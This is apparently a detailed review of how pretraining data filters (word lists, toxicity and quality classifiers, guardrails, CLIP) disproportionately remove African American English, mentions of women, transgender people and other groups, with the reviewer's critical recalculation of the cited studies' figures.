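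The way people write about their work also makes it hard to separate a page's subject from its author. Lucy and colleagues found that pages from high-scoring occupations scored even higher when they used more of the occupation's vocabulary, but in low-scoring occupations such vocabulary didn't help and sometimes lowered the score. A home inspector who writes in detail about roofs and wiring may therefore score no higher than one who writes in generalities. Removal rates by occupation don't distinguish between losing a page that explains how to spot a dangerous fuse box, which a reader could reasonably object to, and losing one that only lists prices and a phone number, which matters little.

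A stronger objection to a popularity-trained classifier's topic preferences is that developers didn't choose them. Developers of a general model probably didn't decide that it should see fewer pages about housing. The classifier learned that preference from the Reddit links used to train it. Olmo 3's developers avoided much of this problem by applying their quality cutoff within each topic. With that method, a classifier can still favour some writers within a topic, but the developers decide how much text about housing to include.

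### Classifiers for educational value

To select pages for FineWeb-Edu, its developers relied on a language model's ratings of educational value instead of votes. According to *GneissWeb*, the standard version keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%, and a looser version keeps 36%. The open model described in *Apertus* (2025) was trained on both versions. Its developers didn't run their toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu because they considered the selection for educational content sufficient.

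Different filters keep different kinds of writing. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small language model, describes FineWeb-Edu as mainly educational material and DCLM, whose filter was trained partly on Reddit data, as more varied and conversational. The model's developers found that each collection did better on different tests, and settled on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. A chatty explanation that fails one filter may pass the other, so mixing collections can recover some of what either leaves out.

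A language model's quality ratings aren't neutral. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to label the quality of individual lines, acknowledges that the model's training data and design influence its labels. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) found in early tests that asking a model to rate general quality could produce inconsistent labels, because "text quality" is ambiguous. The project instead asked about narrower properties, such as whether a page was educational or toxic.

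The smaller classifier that copies the language model's ratings then adds errors of its own. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports a macro F1 of 0.50 for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 0.48 for an Arabic version, where 1 is perfect. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each rating level, then averages the results. Both scores are low, but they count a rating that is off by one level as completely wrong, and such an error changes whether a page is kept only if the page is near the threshold.

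Pages in other languages are at further risk of being misrated if developers reuse the English classifier. The Portuguese developers attribute a mismatch in its ratings of their pages to its English-only training, and they labelled 120,000 Portuguese documents to build their own. For the Arabic model in *Fanar* (2025), developers trained a separate classifier and found advertisements and adult content among the documents it rated lowest. This check suggests that the classifier gives junk low scores, but doesn't show which harmless pages also scored low or who wrote them.

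The data and code for *AboutMe* are public, so anyone could find out by running FineWeb-Edu's classifier on the same 10.3 million websites and comparing the results by occupation and region. Teachers' pages would probably do well. Home inspectors' pages might do better than they did with Reddit-influenced filtering if they explain something, but no better if they mostly advertise.

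## Do the filters remove some dialects more often?

C4's banned-word list removed pages in African American English (AAE) at several times the rate of pages in White-aligned English. A word list can remove AAE pages at a higher rate only if they contain the banned words more often. A classifier can also do so by learning from its training examples to associate the dialect itself with toxicity, and two 2019 studies of tweets found signs of this.

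### How classifiers came to mark AAE as offensive

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate-speech classifiers. Paid raters had labeled about 25,000 tweets in the first collection as hateful, offensive or neither, and about 100,000 in the second as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with the program that Dodge and colleagues later ran on C4. Tweets that the program associated more strongly with AAE were more likely to have been labeled offensive in the first collection (correlation 0.42) and abusive in the second (0.35). The correlations with the hateful label were much weaker, at −0.06 in the first collection and 0.14 in the second.

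The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. They tested each one on tweets it hadn't seen, on 56 million other tweets sorted by estimated dialect, and on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race.

| Tweets | First classifier: "offensive" | Second classifier: "abusive" |
|---|---|---|
| AAE, where raters had not chosen that label | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| White-aligned, where raters had not chosen that label | 9.0% | 4.5% |
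| AAE, in the 56 million | 38.7% | 24.6% |
| White-aligned, in the 56 million | 18.5% | 11.4% |
| By African American participants | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| By white participants | 13.5% | 7.4% |

The first two rows show that the classifiers exaggerated the pattern in the ratings by flagging many AAE tweets that raters had not flagged. The second classifier also missed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that raters had marked as hateful, abusive or spam, but only 4.2% of the AAE ones. The gap is smaller in the last two rows, presumably because many African Americans tweet in AAE only some of the time.

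In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber repeated the test with five collections and a simpler type of classifier. They compared 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used AAE-associated language with 14.5 million by people who mostly used white-aligned language. The classifiers flagged the AAE tweets more often in nine of 11 comparisons, by factors of 1.1 to 2.7. One comparison showed no difference. In the other, a classifier was less likely to label the AAE tweets racist, but it rarely applied that label to either group.

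Differences in vocabulary explain part of this. The reclaimed spelling of the n-word, ending in "-a", was 15 times as common in the AAE tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets containing it, most gaps shrank but didn't disappear. One classifier labeled 42% of these AAE tweets offensive, against 35% of the white-aligned ones. For hate speech, the more serious label, the gap reversed, to 58% of the AAE tweets and 65% of the white-aligned ones, as one would hope if the word is worse coming from a white speaker. The researchers couldn't rule out that other words explained the remaining gaps. The dialect program also relies on vocabulary, so if the same words mark a tweet as AAE and as offensive, the two labels will be correlated regardless of what the classifier has learned about grammar.

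One likely cause is the way researchers gathered the tweets. Several collections began by searching for words from lists such as Hatebase's. Some of those words are common in everyday AAE, so the searches returned a lot of AAE, much of it containing words that raters tend to mark as offensive. This is how Perspective learned to treat "gay" as toxic. Sap and colleagues report that Perspective also gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless.

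The raters are another cause. Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 tweets and told some of them the author's likely dialect or likely race. Raters given neither said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.1% for raters told the dialect and 30.1% for those told the race. The lower figures aren't necessarily the right ones, since some raters may have been trying not to seem prejudiced. But the tweets were the same, so the ratings depended partly on who the raters thought had written them.

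Hiring more Black raters might not solve this. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found, contrary to its hypothesis, that raters' race made no difference to how they rated AAE posts, but raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate those posts as racist.

### What later classifiers changed

Researchers soon built classifiers that were less sensitive to dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) used adversarial training. One part of the system was trained to predict whether a text was in AAE, while another was trained to remove the information needed for that prediction. The resulting classifier flagged far fewer harmless AAE tweets than before and detected hate speech almost as well.

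This showed that the problem was fixable, but developers may not have fixed it. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) still described current systems as associating AAE with toxicity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, still relies on the two 2019 studies as evidence that automated moderation penalises dialect.

The 2019 figures don't apply directly to pretraining because they come from classifiers trained and tested on tweets. Dolma's toxicity filter, for example, was trained on rated forum comments and runs on web pages, so its effect on dialects needs to be tested on web pages.

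### How much AAE is in training collections?

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the dialect program on 12 mostly English pretraining collections. They counted a document as AAE if AAE was the program's most likely label for it. For the four largest collections, they used samples of 250 gigabytes.

| Collection | Main method of selection | Documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|---|
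| RedPajama v2 | Light cleaning only | 0.18% |
| Dolma | Shape rules and toxicity classifiers | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | Blocked sites and shape rules | 0.12% |
| The Pile | Mixed sources | 0.08% |
| C4 | Shape rules and banned-word list | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | Links from Reddit | 0.03% |
| Dolmino mix (OLMo 2) | Mixed sources | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | Blocked sites and shape rules | 0.03% |
| OLMo mix (OLMo 2) | Mixed sources | 0.02% |
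| DCLM | Classifier trained partly on ELI5 | 0.01% |
| RedPajama v1 | Mixed sources, with a classifier for Wikipedia-like pages | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier for educational value | 0.0009% |

The researchers treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because it deliberately keeps only educational text. The figures for RedPajama v2 and the OLMo mix are uncertain, since the paper's document counts give 0.39% and 0.13% instead. Even so, AAE is very rare in all 12 collections.

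Filtering isn't the only reason AAE is rare in these collections. Even in the most lightly filtered one, which has the largest share, it accounts for only about one document in 550. People use AAE mostly in speech and informal writing, and most of the web is other kinds of text. In the 59 million tweets behind Davidson and colleagues' comparison, about 1.9% came from people who mostly used AAE-associated language, around ten times the share in RedPajama v2. Messages to chatbots also seem to contain more of it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) searched 162,842 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and found at least one grammatical feature of AAE in 0.50%, against a false-alarm rate of 0.03% on plain English. The comparison is rough, because a single feature is a looser criterion than AAE being the most likely label for a whole document, and the messages had already been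 through a toxicity filter.

In the table, the AAE share of FineWeb-Edu, a selection from FineWeb, is about 30 times smaller than FineWeb's. A page labelled AAE therefore seems to have been about 30 times less likely than the average FineWeb page to pass the educational filter, a much wider gap than C4's word list produced. Whether this is a loss depends on what the removed pages contained.

### The word list's effect on C4, recalculated

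C4 allows a more exact calculation, because Deas and colleagues counted AAE documents in the versions with and without the word list.

| | All documents | Labelled AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 447,032 |
| With the word list (C4) | 365 million | 280,604 |
| Removed | 30 million | 166,428 |
| Share removed | 7.6% | 37.2% |

The list removed documents labelled AAE almost five times as often as documents in general. Dodge and colleagues had used the same dialect program and found a somewhat higher removal rate for AAE documents, 42%. Both counts support the conclusion that removal was unequal. But only about one in 180 of the removed documents was labelled AAE, so a developer who read a random hundred of the removed documents would probably see none.

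### What the dialect program labels as AAE

All these figures depend on the dialect program, which classifies text by its vocabulary and doesn't check grammar. *How AI Fails* (2025), which describes a teaching tool about dialect bias, reports that the program gave the tweet "Roll Tide Roll!!! #2013 BCS National Champions" a 97.5% probability of being White-aligned. "Roll Tide" is the cheer of the University of Alabama's sports teams, and Black fans presumably use it too.

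Deas and colleagues asked three native AAE speakers trained in linguistics or language technology to read 1,054 C4 texts that the program had labelled AAE. The annotators looked for any recognisable features of the dialect.

| Program's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
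| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The program was right about 42% of the time, weighted by the number of documents. It was right least often when it was most confident. Many of the documents it wrongly labeled as AAE were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. These lists can consist almost entirely of words that the program associates with AAE, while a real paragraph of AAE also contains many words that everyone uses. Other mislabeled documents were in different varieties, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

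The annotators saw only texts that the program gave at least a 0.5 probability of being AAE. These make up about 60,000 of the 280,604 documents that it labelled AAE in C4. The program labelled the other four-fifths AAE because that was the most likely of four options, though its probability was below 0.5. Nobody has checked how many of them are AAE. If 42% of them also had AAE features, C4 would contain about 118,000 documents with such features, or one in 3,100.

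These errors could make the 37% removal rate too low, because the annotators found real AAE more often among the texts the word list had removed than among those it had kept. If, for example, 60% of the removed documents and 40% of the kept ones were genuine, the list would have removed about 99,900 of 212,100 genuine documents, or 47%. The finding that the list removes AAE more often is therefore more reliable than the estimates of how much AAE there is.

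### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues tested how 16 newer filters treat AAE by running them on equal numbers of RedPajama v2 documents labelled AAE and White-aligned. The filters included a language identifier, Dolma's toxicity classifier, the classifiers used for DCLM, the Pile and FineWeb-Edu, and language models that rate text quality. To put the scores on a common scale, they subtracted each filter's mean and divided by its standard deviation, then compared the averages for the two dialects.

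Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE documents lower scores on average, which makes those documents more likely to be removed. Dolma's toxicity classifier and the language identifier were among the 13. The language identifier's low scores aren't a new finding, since Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language identifiers often classify AAE as non-English. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as the example of good text. They may be exceptions because Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, and many of the documents labelled AAE are also about musicians.

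The count of 13 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used only documents with a dialect probability of at least 0.8, but in C4 their annotators found AAE in less than a third of the texts with probabilities that high. If RedPajama v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents in the test were not AAE, and a quality filter that scores a list of rappers' names below a news article is working as intended. The AAE documents were also about a third shorter, and some quality classifiers give shorter texts lower scores. Four of the 16 filters appear to be different ratings from a single tool, QuRating. The comparison also measures average scores rather than removals, and a small difference in averages could have anywhere from no effect to a large effect on removals, depending on the filter's threshold.

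In a second test, the researchers ran the same filters on transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers, hip-hop lyrics and tweets labelled AAE. Only the tweets depended on the dialect program. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the conversations than the other two kinds of text, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. The test shows that filters treat different kinds of AAE differently, but it can't show bias against the dialect as a whole because it included no white English for comparison. The filters seem to respond to slang and swearing, which are far more common in the lyrics and tweets than in the conversations, although the texts also differed enormously in length.

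Most filters thus favour the kind of AAE closest to everyday speech, but few transcripts of it are online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect the amount and kind of AAE in a collection more than the filters do. They could match only 5% of C4's AAE-labelled texts to a list of popular websites with known subjects, and most of the matched texts came from entertainment sites.

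### What the surviving text is like

A developer who wanted more AAE in a training set could drop the word list, which would restore the 166,428 documents it removed from C4. Much of the restored text would not be people writing naturally in their own dialect. In the version of C4 without the list, about 15% of the documents labelled AAE share a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, compared with 12% in C4 itself. Lyrics are a real part of Black culture, but they are a poor guide to how someone would phrase a question to a chatbot.

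Of the C4 texts in which the annotators found features of AAE, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those (70%) didn't seem to have a human author. The rest included forum posts that exaggerated the dialect and companies' social media posts that used it to sell things, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below." Combined with the earlier 42%, this means that of every 100 C4 documents the program labels AAE with a probability of at least 0.5, perhaps 20 contain AAE written by a native speaker.

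The annotators also considered whether a language model should ever produce such text. They judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4 inappropriate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both rates were higher in the version of C4 made without the word list, so the list did remove some of what it was meant to remove. But the annotators' agreement was only slightly better than chance on what was inappropriate (Cohen's kappa 0.19) and no better than chance on stereotypes (−0.02), so the two percentages reflect individual opinions more than the texts themselves. The annotators agreed much more on whether a native speaker had written a text (0.62).

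The word list also reduced some grammatical features of AAE more than others. The researchers used a program that detects 17 constructions and found that all of them became less common after filtering. The omission of "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent feature before filtering and one of the most affected. Because AAE varies by region and class, the list may have removed more of some speakers' English than others'.

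Adding text from well-chosen sources would probably represent AAE speakers better than loosening a filter would. But Deas and colleagues warn that collecting people's speech without their consent could expose private information, and they recommend involving AAE speakers in choosing the sources.

### Indian, Nigerian and other Englishes

The most direct evidence on Englishes outside the United States comes from Soldaini and colleagues, who developed Dolma and tested their toxicity classifier for dialect bias. They counted how many comments it marked as toxic in Reddit forums devoted to particular countries, using only forums with more than 50,000 comments. The difference between any two countries was under 5% at every threshold they tried, and they concluded that there was little or no bias.

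That conclusion may be too favorable. If the 5% means percentage points, as it appears to, the classifier could pass the test while flagging 3% of comments from one country and 7% from another, so the second country would lose more than twice as large a share of its text. The check also relies on commenters living in the country and writing in its variety of English, which the developers call a "crude proxy". A forum about Nigeria may have many members who live abroad, and Nigerians who use Reddit may write differently from those who don't. The check further relies on people being equally abusive everywhere.

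The check compared countries, so it couldn't reveal bias against a dialect within one of them. Deas and colleagues later found that the same project's toxicity classifier gave less favourable scores to documents labelled AAE. The two results are compatible, because a filter can treat American and Indian commenters alike on average while treating some Americans worse than others.

Soldaini and colleagues tested Dolma's language filter on the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing that local experts gathered in places including India, Jamaica, Singapore and East Africa. At Dolma's threshold of 0.5, the filter recognised every document as English. *AboutMe* found that language identifiers remove Asian web pages more often, but many of those pages contained paragraphs in another language, whereas the corpus contains documents that experts chose as examples of English.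 The filter may therefore rarely remove local varieties of English when the writer uses only English.

Other evidence is about what the data contains rather than what filters remove. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) traces a bias towards American English through pretraining and post-training data. That bias could exist without any filter, because so many web pages are American. *Answering in the User's Variety* found Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, in 0.04% of chatbot messages, a twelfth of its figure for AAE. Such varieties are also hard to count with the tools used for AAE. One of the C4 texts that Deas and colleagues give as an example of hip-hop lyrics ("Catch am, catch am!") is apparently in Nigerian Pidgin. The program that classified it has only four categories, all based on the US census, so it can't label Pidgin separately.

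### Dialects of other languages

*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested how three small language models, rather than pretraining filters, rated statements for toxicity from 1 to 5. The statements covered 60 varieties of ten languages or language groups, including nine of Arabic and 24 of Finnish. The test is still relevant because newer classifiers such as HarmFormer and Celadon were trained on labels from language models. The tested models date from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

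The researchers started from English statements that people had already rated, then produced the other versions mainly by machine translation or by applying known dialect rules. For each language they calculated a consistency score:

1 − average of |accuracy on the standard variety − accuracy on a dialect|

A consistency score of 100% means that the model was equally accurate on every variety. Phi-3 and Aya-23 averaged over 98%. NeMo averaged 94%, with its lowest scores for Latvian (86%) and Finnish (87.5%). For English, all three models scored between 96% and 98% and were most accurate on the standard variety. For several other languages, at least one model was most accurate on a non-standard variety.

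A model can be highly consistent and still often be wrong about both varieties, and these models agreed with the human ratings only about half the time. The measure also ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose a model rates 100 harmless and 100 toxic statements in each variety. It wrongly flags 10 harmless statements and misses 30 toxic ones in the standard variety, but wrongly flags 30 and misses 10 in the dialect. Its accuracy is 80% in both, so its consistency is perfect, but a filter based on its ratings would remove three times as many harmless texts in the dialect.

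Machine-made dialect is also a weak substitute for real dialect, because a program that changes a sentence's grammar won't add the slang, jokes and reclaimed insults that caused most of the filtering problems with AAE. The only natural speech in the test came from one Bengali speaker from Dhaka, who restated the sentences in their own words for a speech-recognition program to transcribe.

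## Do the filters remove mentions of some groups more often?

Dialect tests measure how much text written by a group is removed, but a filter can also remove text about the group, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure this by checking how often filters remove mentions of the group, such as people's names or words like "transgender". A mention may come from an obituary, an insult or the title of a pornographic video, so a high removal rate doesn't necessarily mean that the filter removed text worth keeping.

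### Named people in Common Crawl

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted mentions of named people in five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. They used a program to find people's names and match them to Wikipedia articles, then looked up each person's gender, origin and occupation in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They sorted the resulting mentions, about 128,000 per sample, into four groups by gender and by whether the person was Western or "post-colonial". "Post-colonial" roughly covers people from formerly colonised countries outside the West and minorities within it, such as African Americans.

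They ran seven filters separately on the text containing these mentions. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

| Filter | Western men removed | Post-colonial men removed | Western women removed | Post-colonial women removed | Women's share of remaining mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 21.2% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
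| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 21.5% |
| Dolma's classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 21.4% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% | 21.4% |
| Classifier for Wikipedia-like text | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% | 22.1% |
| Classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% | 24.7% |

The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% of every group's mentions. Dolma's classifier removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men, and Profanity-check did so at four times the rate. Perspective's gap was negligible, with about four extra mentions of Western women removed per sample. The C4 word list removed considerably more of every group's mentions, and its removal rate for Western women was almost twice that for Western men. The two quality filters removed far more still, and their removal rates were higher for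 men than for women.

### Does the table support the headline?

The paper concludes that word lists and toxicity classifiers systematically worsen women's under-representation. Its table supports this for women as a whole, though the effect is tiny for most of the filters, and under the Hatebase list Western women lost slightly less than post-colonial men. The introduction makes the stronger claim that women are the group most affected by filtering strategies, which doesn't match the results for the two quality filters.

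The abstract also refers to vulnerable groups in general, but the results by origin are mixed. The C4 list removed a smaller share of mentions of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender. Only the Hatebase list removed a larger share for both post-colonial men and women.

Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the quality filters out of their conclusion about women. Those filters keep most toxic text, so the researchers don't count the loss of mentions of men as a side effect of removing harm. That is reasonable for judging the side effects of harm reduction, but a model can't learn from a missing sentence, whatever the reason for its removal. The Reddit-trained classifier removed about 9,100 mentions of women per sample, compared with 1,100 for the C4 list. It also raised women's share of the remaining mentions by 3.2 percentage points, while the C4 list lowered it by 0.3. Popularity-trained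 filters therefore seem to affect representation more than toxicity filters do, and in this test the effect favoured women.

However, the comparison probably understates the effect of the C4 list. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied word lists and toxicity classifiers to single sentences, whereas C4's developers removed whole pages, which made up 21% of the text. If that rule also removed 21% of mentions, and women's mentions were still 1.8 times as likely to be removed as men's, women's share of mentions would fall from 21.5% to about 18%. That shift would be about as large as the one the Reddit-trained classifier caused, but in the opposite direction. The true effect may be smaller, because many pages mention both men and women, and removing a page removes both.

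The quality filters in the test were also milder than many real ones. The Reddit-trained classifier kept 58% of mentions, whereas DCLM's developers kept only the top-scoring 10% of documents. A stricter threshold could change women's share by more, or in the opposite direction. The paper doesn't explain why men lost more. Subject matter is a likely cause, since it strongly affected similar classifiers' scores for school newspapers and personal websites.

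All these figures cover only people with Wikipedia articles, most of whom are men and most of whom are Western. They leave out a nurse named in a local paper, unless the program mistakes her for someone famous. They also leave out sentences about "women", "immigrants" or "my wife".

### Whose names the harm filters removed

The occupations of the people named help explain the gap between men and women. Among Western women, "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation in the removed mentions, although it wasn't among the five most common before filtering. "Model" also joined the top five for post-colonial women. For Western men, the five most common occupations were the same before and after: writer, politician, actor, film actor and television actor.

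Some of the extra mentions of women lost therefore come from text about pornography, which the filters were meant to remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing it isn't necessarily bad. They don't report how many mentions come from each occupation, so the rest of the gap could be anything from a few sentences about actresses to most of the loss. Recalculating the rates without performers in pornography would help show how large it is.

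Names can also match entries on a word list. Sentences about men called Dick probably raised the C4 list's removal rate for men, and without them the gap between men and women would be wider.

### Transgender people, women and Central Americans

Stranisci and colleagues later looked at a wider range of groups. They searched a sample of about 103,000 Common Crawl documents for named people and words for gender or nationality. They tested four pretraining filters and three chatbot guardrails. One of the filters, HateBERT, is a classifier based on a language model trained on posts from banned Reddit forums. The table gives the share of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged.

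| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
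| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

The paper describes the rates as shares of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. The second column therefore doesn't show that the C4 list removes three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. In the earlier paper, which started from all mentions of named people, the same list removed between 1.6% and 4.2%.

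A filter's rate within a flagged set can even be higher for the group whose mentions it flags less often overall. In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, filters might flag 100 sentences about the first group, 80 of them because of the C4 list, and 1,000 about the second, 500 of them because of the list. Within the flagged sentences, the list's rate is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second. But the list flagged only 0.8% of all sentences about the first group and 5% of all sentences about the second.

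The paper's description of the set also conflicts with its numbers. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 76.9% for men and 93.1% for women. Either the set included sentences that no filter had flagged, or the researchers calculated the rates in some other way. The table is therefore better evidence of how the filters differ than of how much text any group loses.

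The results for transgender people were mixed. The C4 list and the three guardrails flagged sentences about them more often than sentences about cisgender people, but the Hatebase list and Dolma's classifier flagged them less often. The four higher rates aren't independent evidence, because the guardrails tend to agree with the C4 list, which consists mostly of sexual words. Pornographic sites may use words for transgender people as categories, as they probably do with "lesbian", and the paper doesn't separate such pages from news, memoirs or medical advice. The C4 list flagged 66.9% of sentences about nonbinary people, well above its rate for men, but Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged them less often than sentences about men, one slightly and the other considerably.

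Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the Central American sentences, compared with 26.2% for all other regions combined. The Central American figures are the hardest to interpret because the paper doesn't give the number of sentences behind them, only that each region in the main analysis had at least 50, out of 9,975 for all regions. The 0.2% rate in the table implies at least 400, because a single flagged sentence in a smaller set would round to a higher percentage.

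The bigger problem is that those sentences may not be independent. Nearly all of them set off the same three systems, which is much more likely if they are near-copies of one escort advertisement than if they are hundreds of unrelated passages about Guatemala, Panama and Costa Rica. The paper calculates its confidence intervals as if every sentence were independent, although its calculations of agreement between systems allow for sentences from the same document. Without examples or a count of the websites involved, the result shouldn't be taken as a finding about Central Americans in general.

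### Does the word itself raise the score?

Changing only the word for a group in a sentence can show whether a system reacts to that word or to the text around it, which counting flagged mentions can't do. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. It replaced words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority group in about 25,700 template sentences and 9,200 real ones, then compared the scores.

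Words for LGBTQ people raised the score in every service and in both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a sentence from 0.6 past a threshold of 0.8. But words for Latino people usually produced lower scores than words for white people.

This is much better evidence that the services react to identity words than the rates in the flagged set. But it applies to five moderation services in 2024, and only Perspective is known from the earlier tests to have served as a pretraining filter. When the researchers read samples of false positives, they attributed only 6% of Perspective's to a neutral mention of a group, compared with 15–27% for the other services. They attributed more of Perspective's errors to slurs than to neutral mentions.

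On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements in which any hatred is implied rather than stated, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. This tendency to miss hateful text may partly explain its very low removal rates in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test.

Language models also had trouble judging context in *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), which tested eight moderation systems and general models on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. No system reliably agreed with them, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are about two years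 old, so current ones may do better. But models of that generation labelled the training data for HarmFormer and Celadon.

### What two annotators would keep

In Stranisci and colleagues' study, two linguistics students annotated 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

The two students agreed on 85% of the 500 sentences and disagreed on the other 75 or so. But both chose "keep" most of the time, so they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.46.

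The sample's extra disputed sentences also affect the keep rate, because they are probably easier to defend than sentences that every system flagged. If the students would keep 95% of disputed sentences and 70% of undisputed ones, reducing the disputed share of the sample from 80% to 40% would lower the keep rate from 90% to 80%. Most of the flagged text might still be worth keeping, but 88.5% is probably too high an estimate for an ordinary crawl.

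The students often kept text for reasons unrelated to identity. The most common reason was practical information (76 sentences), followed by political viewpoints (54) and the representation of a group (37). One of the practical sentences that Dolma's classifier had flagged explains how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it.

Some of their other decisions are debatable. They marked 22 sentences to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible, including an advertisement for "call girls in Hyderabad". They marked 41 others to remove because those sentences treated sex workers as commodities. An advertisement for escorts could reasonably go in either group, and keeping or removing one would hardly change what a model learns about sex workers' lives.

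### What the filters missed

The same researchers ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged. Each guardrail flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5–4.2%) as unsafe, mostly for content that a toxicity filter isn't meant to catch. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters was built to detect. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics.

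MD-Judge's results are more relevant because three of the filters also target its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups. It put 2,948 unflagged sentences in that category. Many of those are probably false alarms, because the students often disagreed with guardrails. But some sentences that the students would have removed passed all four filters, including a politely worded offer of escort services and an advertisement for cannabis sweets.

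### Captions and faces

A filter can remove mentions of some groups more often than others even if it doesn't look for toxicity. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied DataComp, a benchmark for choosing the pairs of images and captions that train image models. Its standard filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers. The filter scores how well each image's list matches its caption's and keeps the top 30% of pairs. The researchers applied it to 12.8 million pairs and were left with 3.84 million.

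Captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Dodge and colleagues had found a similar pattern with C4's word list, but CLIP has no list of banned words and wasn't trained to detect toxicity. Captions with these five words may not have passed less often than the average caption, because some of the captions they were compared with passed unusually often. Those containing "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, twice the overall rate.

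For the images, Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-recognition service to estimate age and gender in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. The pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher for pictures labelled male than for those labelled female. There were 42.1% more male than female pictures before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41% to 38%. Men were more common and passed more often at older ages, including among people in their sixties, but the pattern was reversed among people under about 20.

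Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that groups that start with fewer pictures also lose a larger share of them. The pattern didn't hold for race. White faces made up about two-thirds of the pictures, but pictures that CLIP grouped with Black faces passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian ones.

A computer guessed these labels from people's appearance. The study also doesn't show that changing a person's age or gender would change a picture's score. For example, older women may appear more often on sites with careless captions. CLIP would then give their pictures lower scores because of the captions, and the filtered collection would still contain fewer older women.

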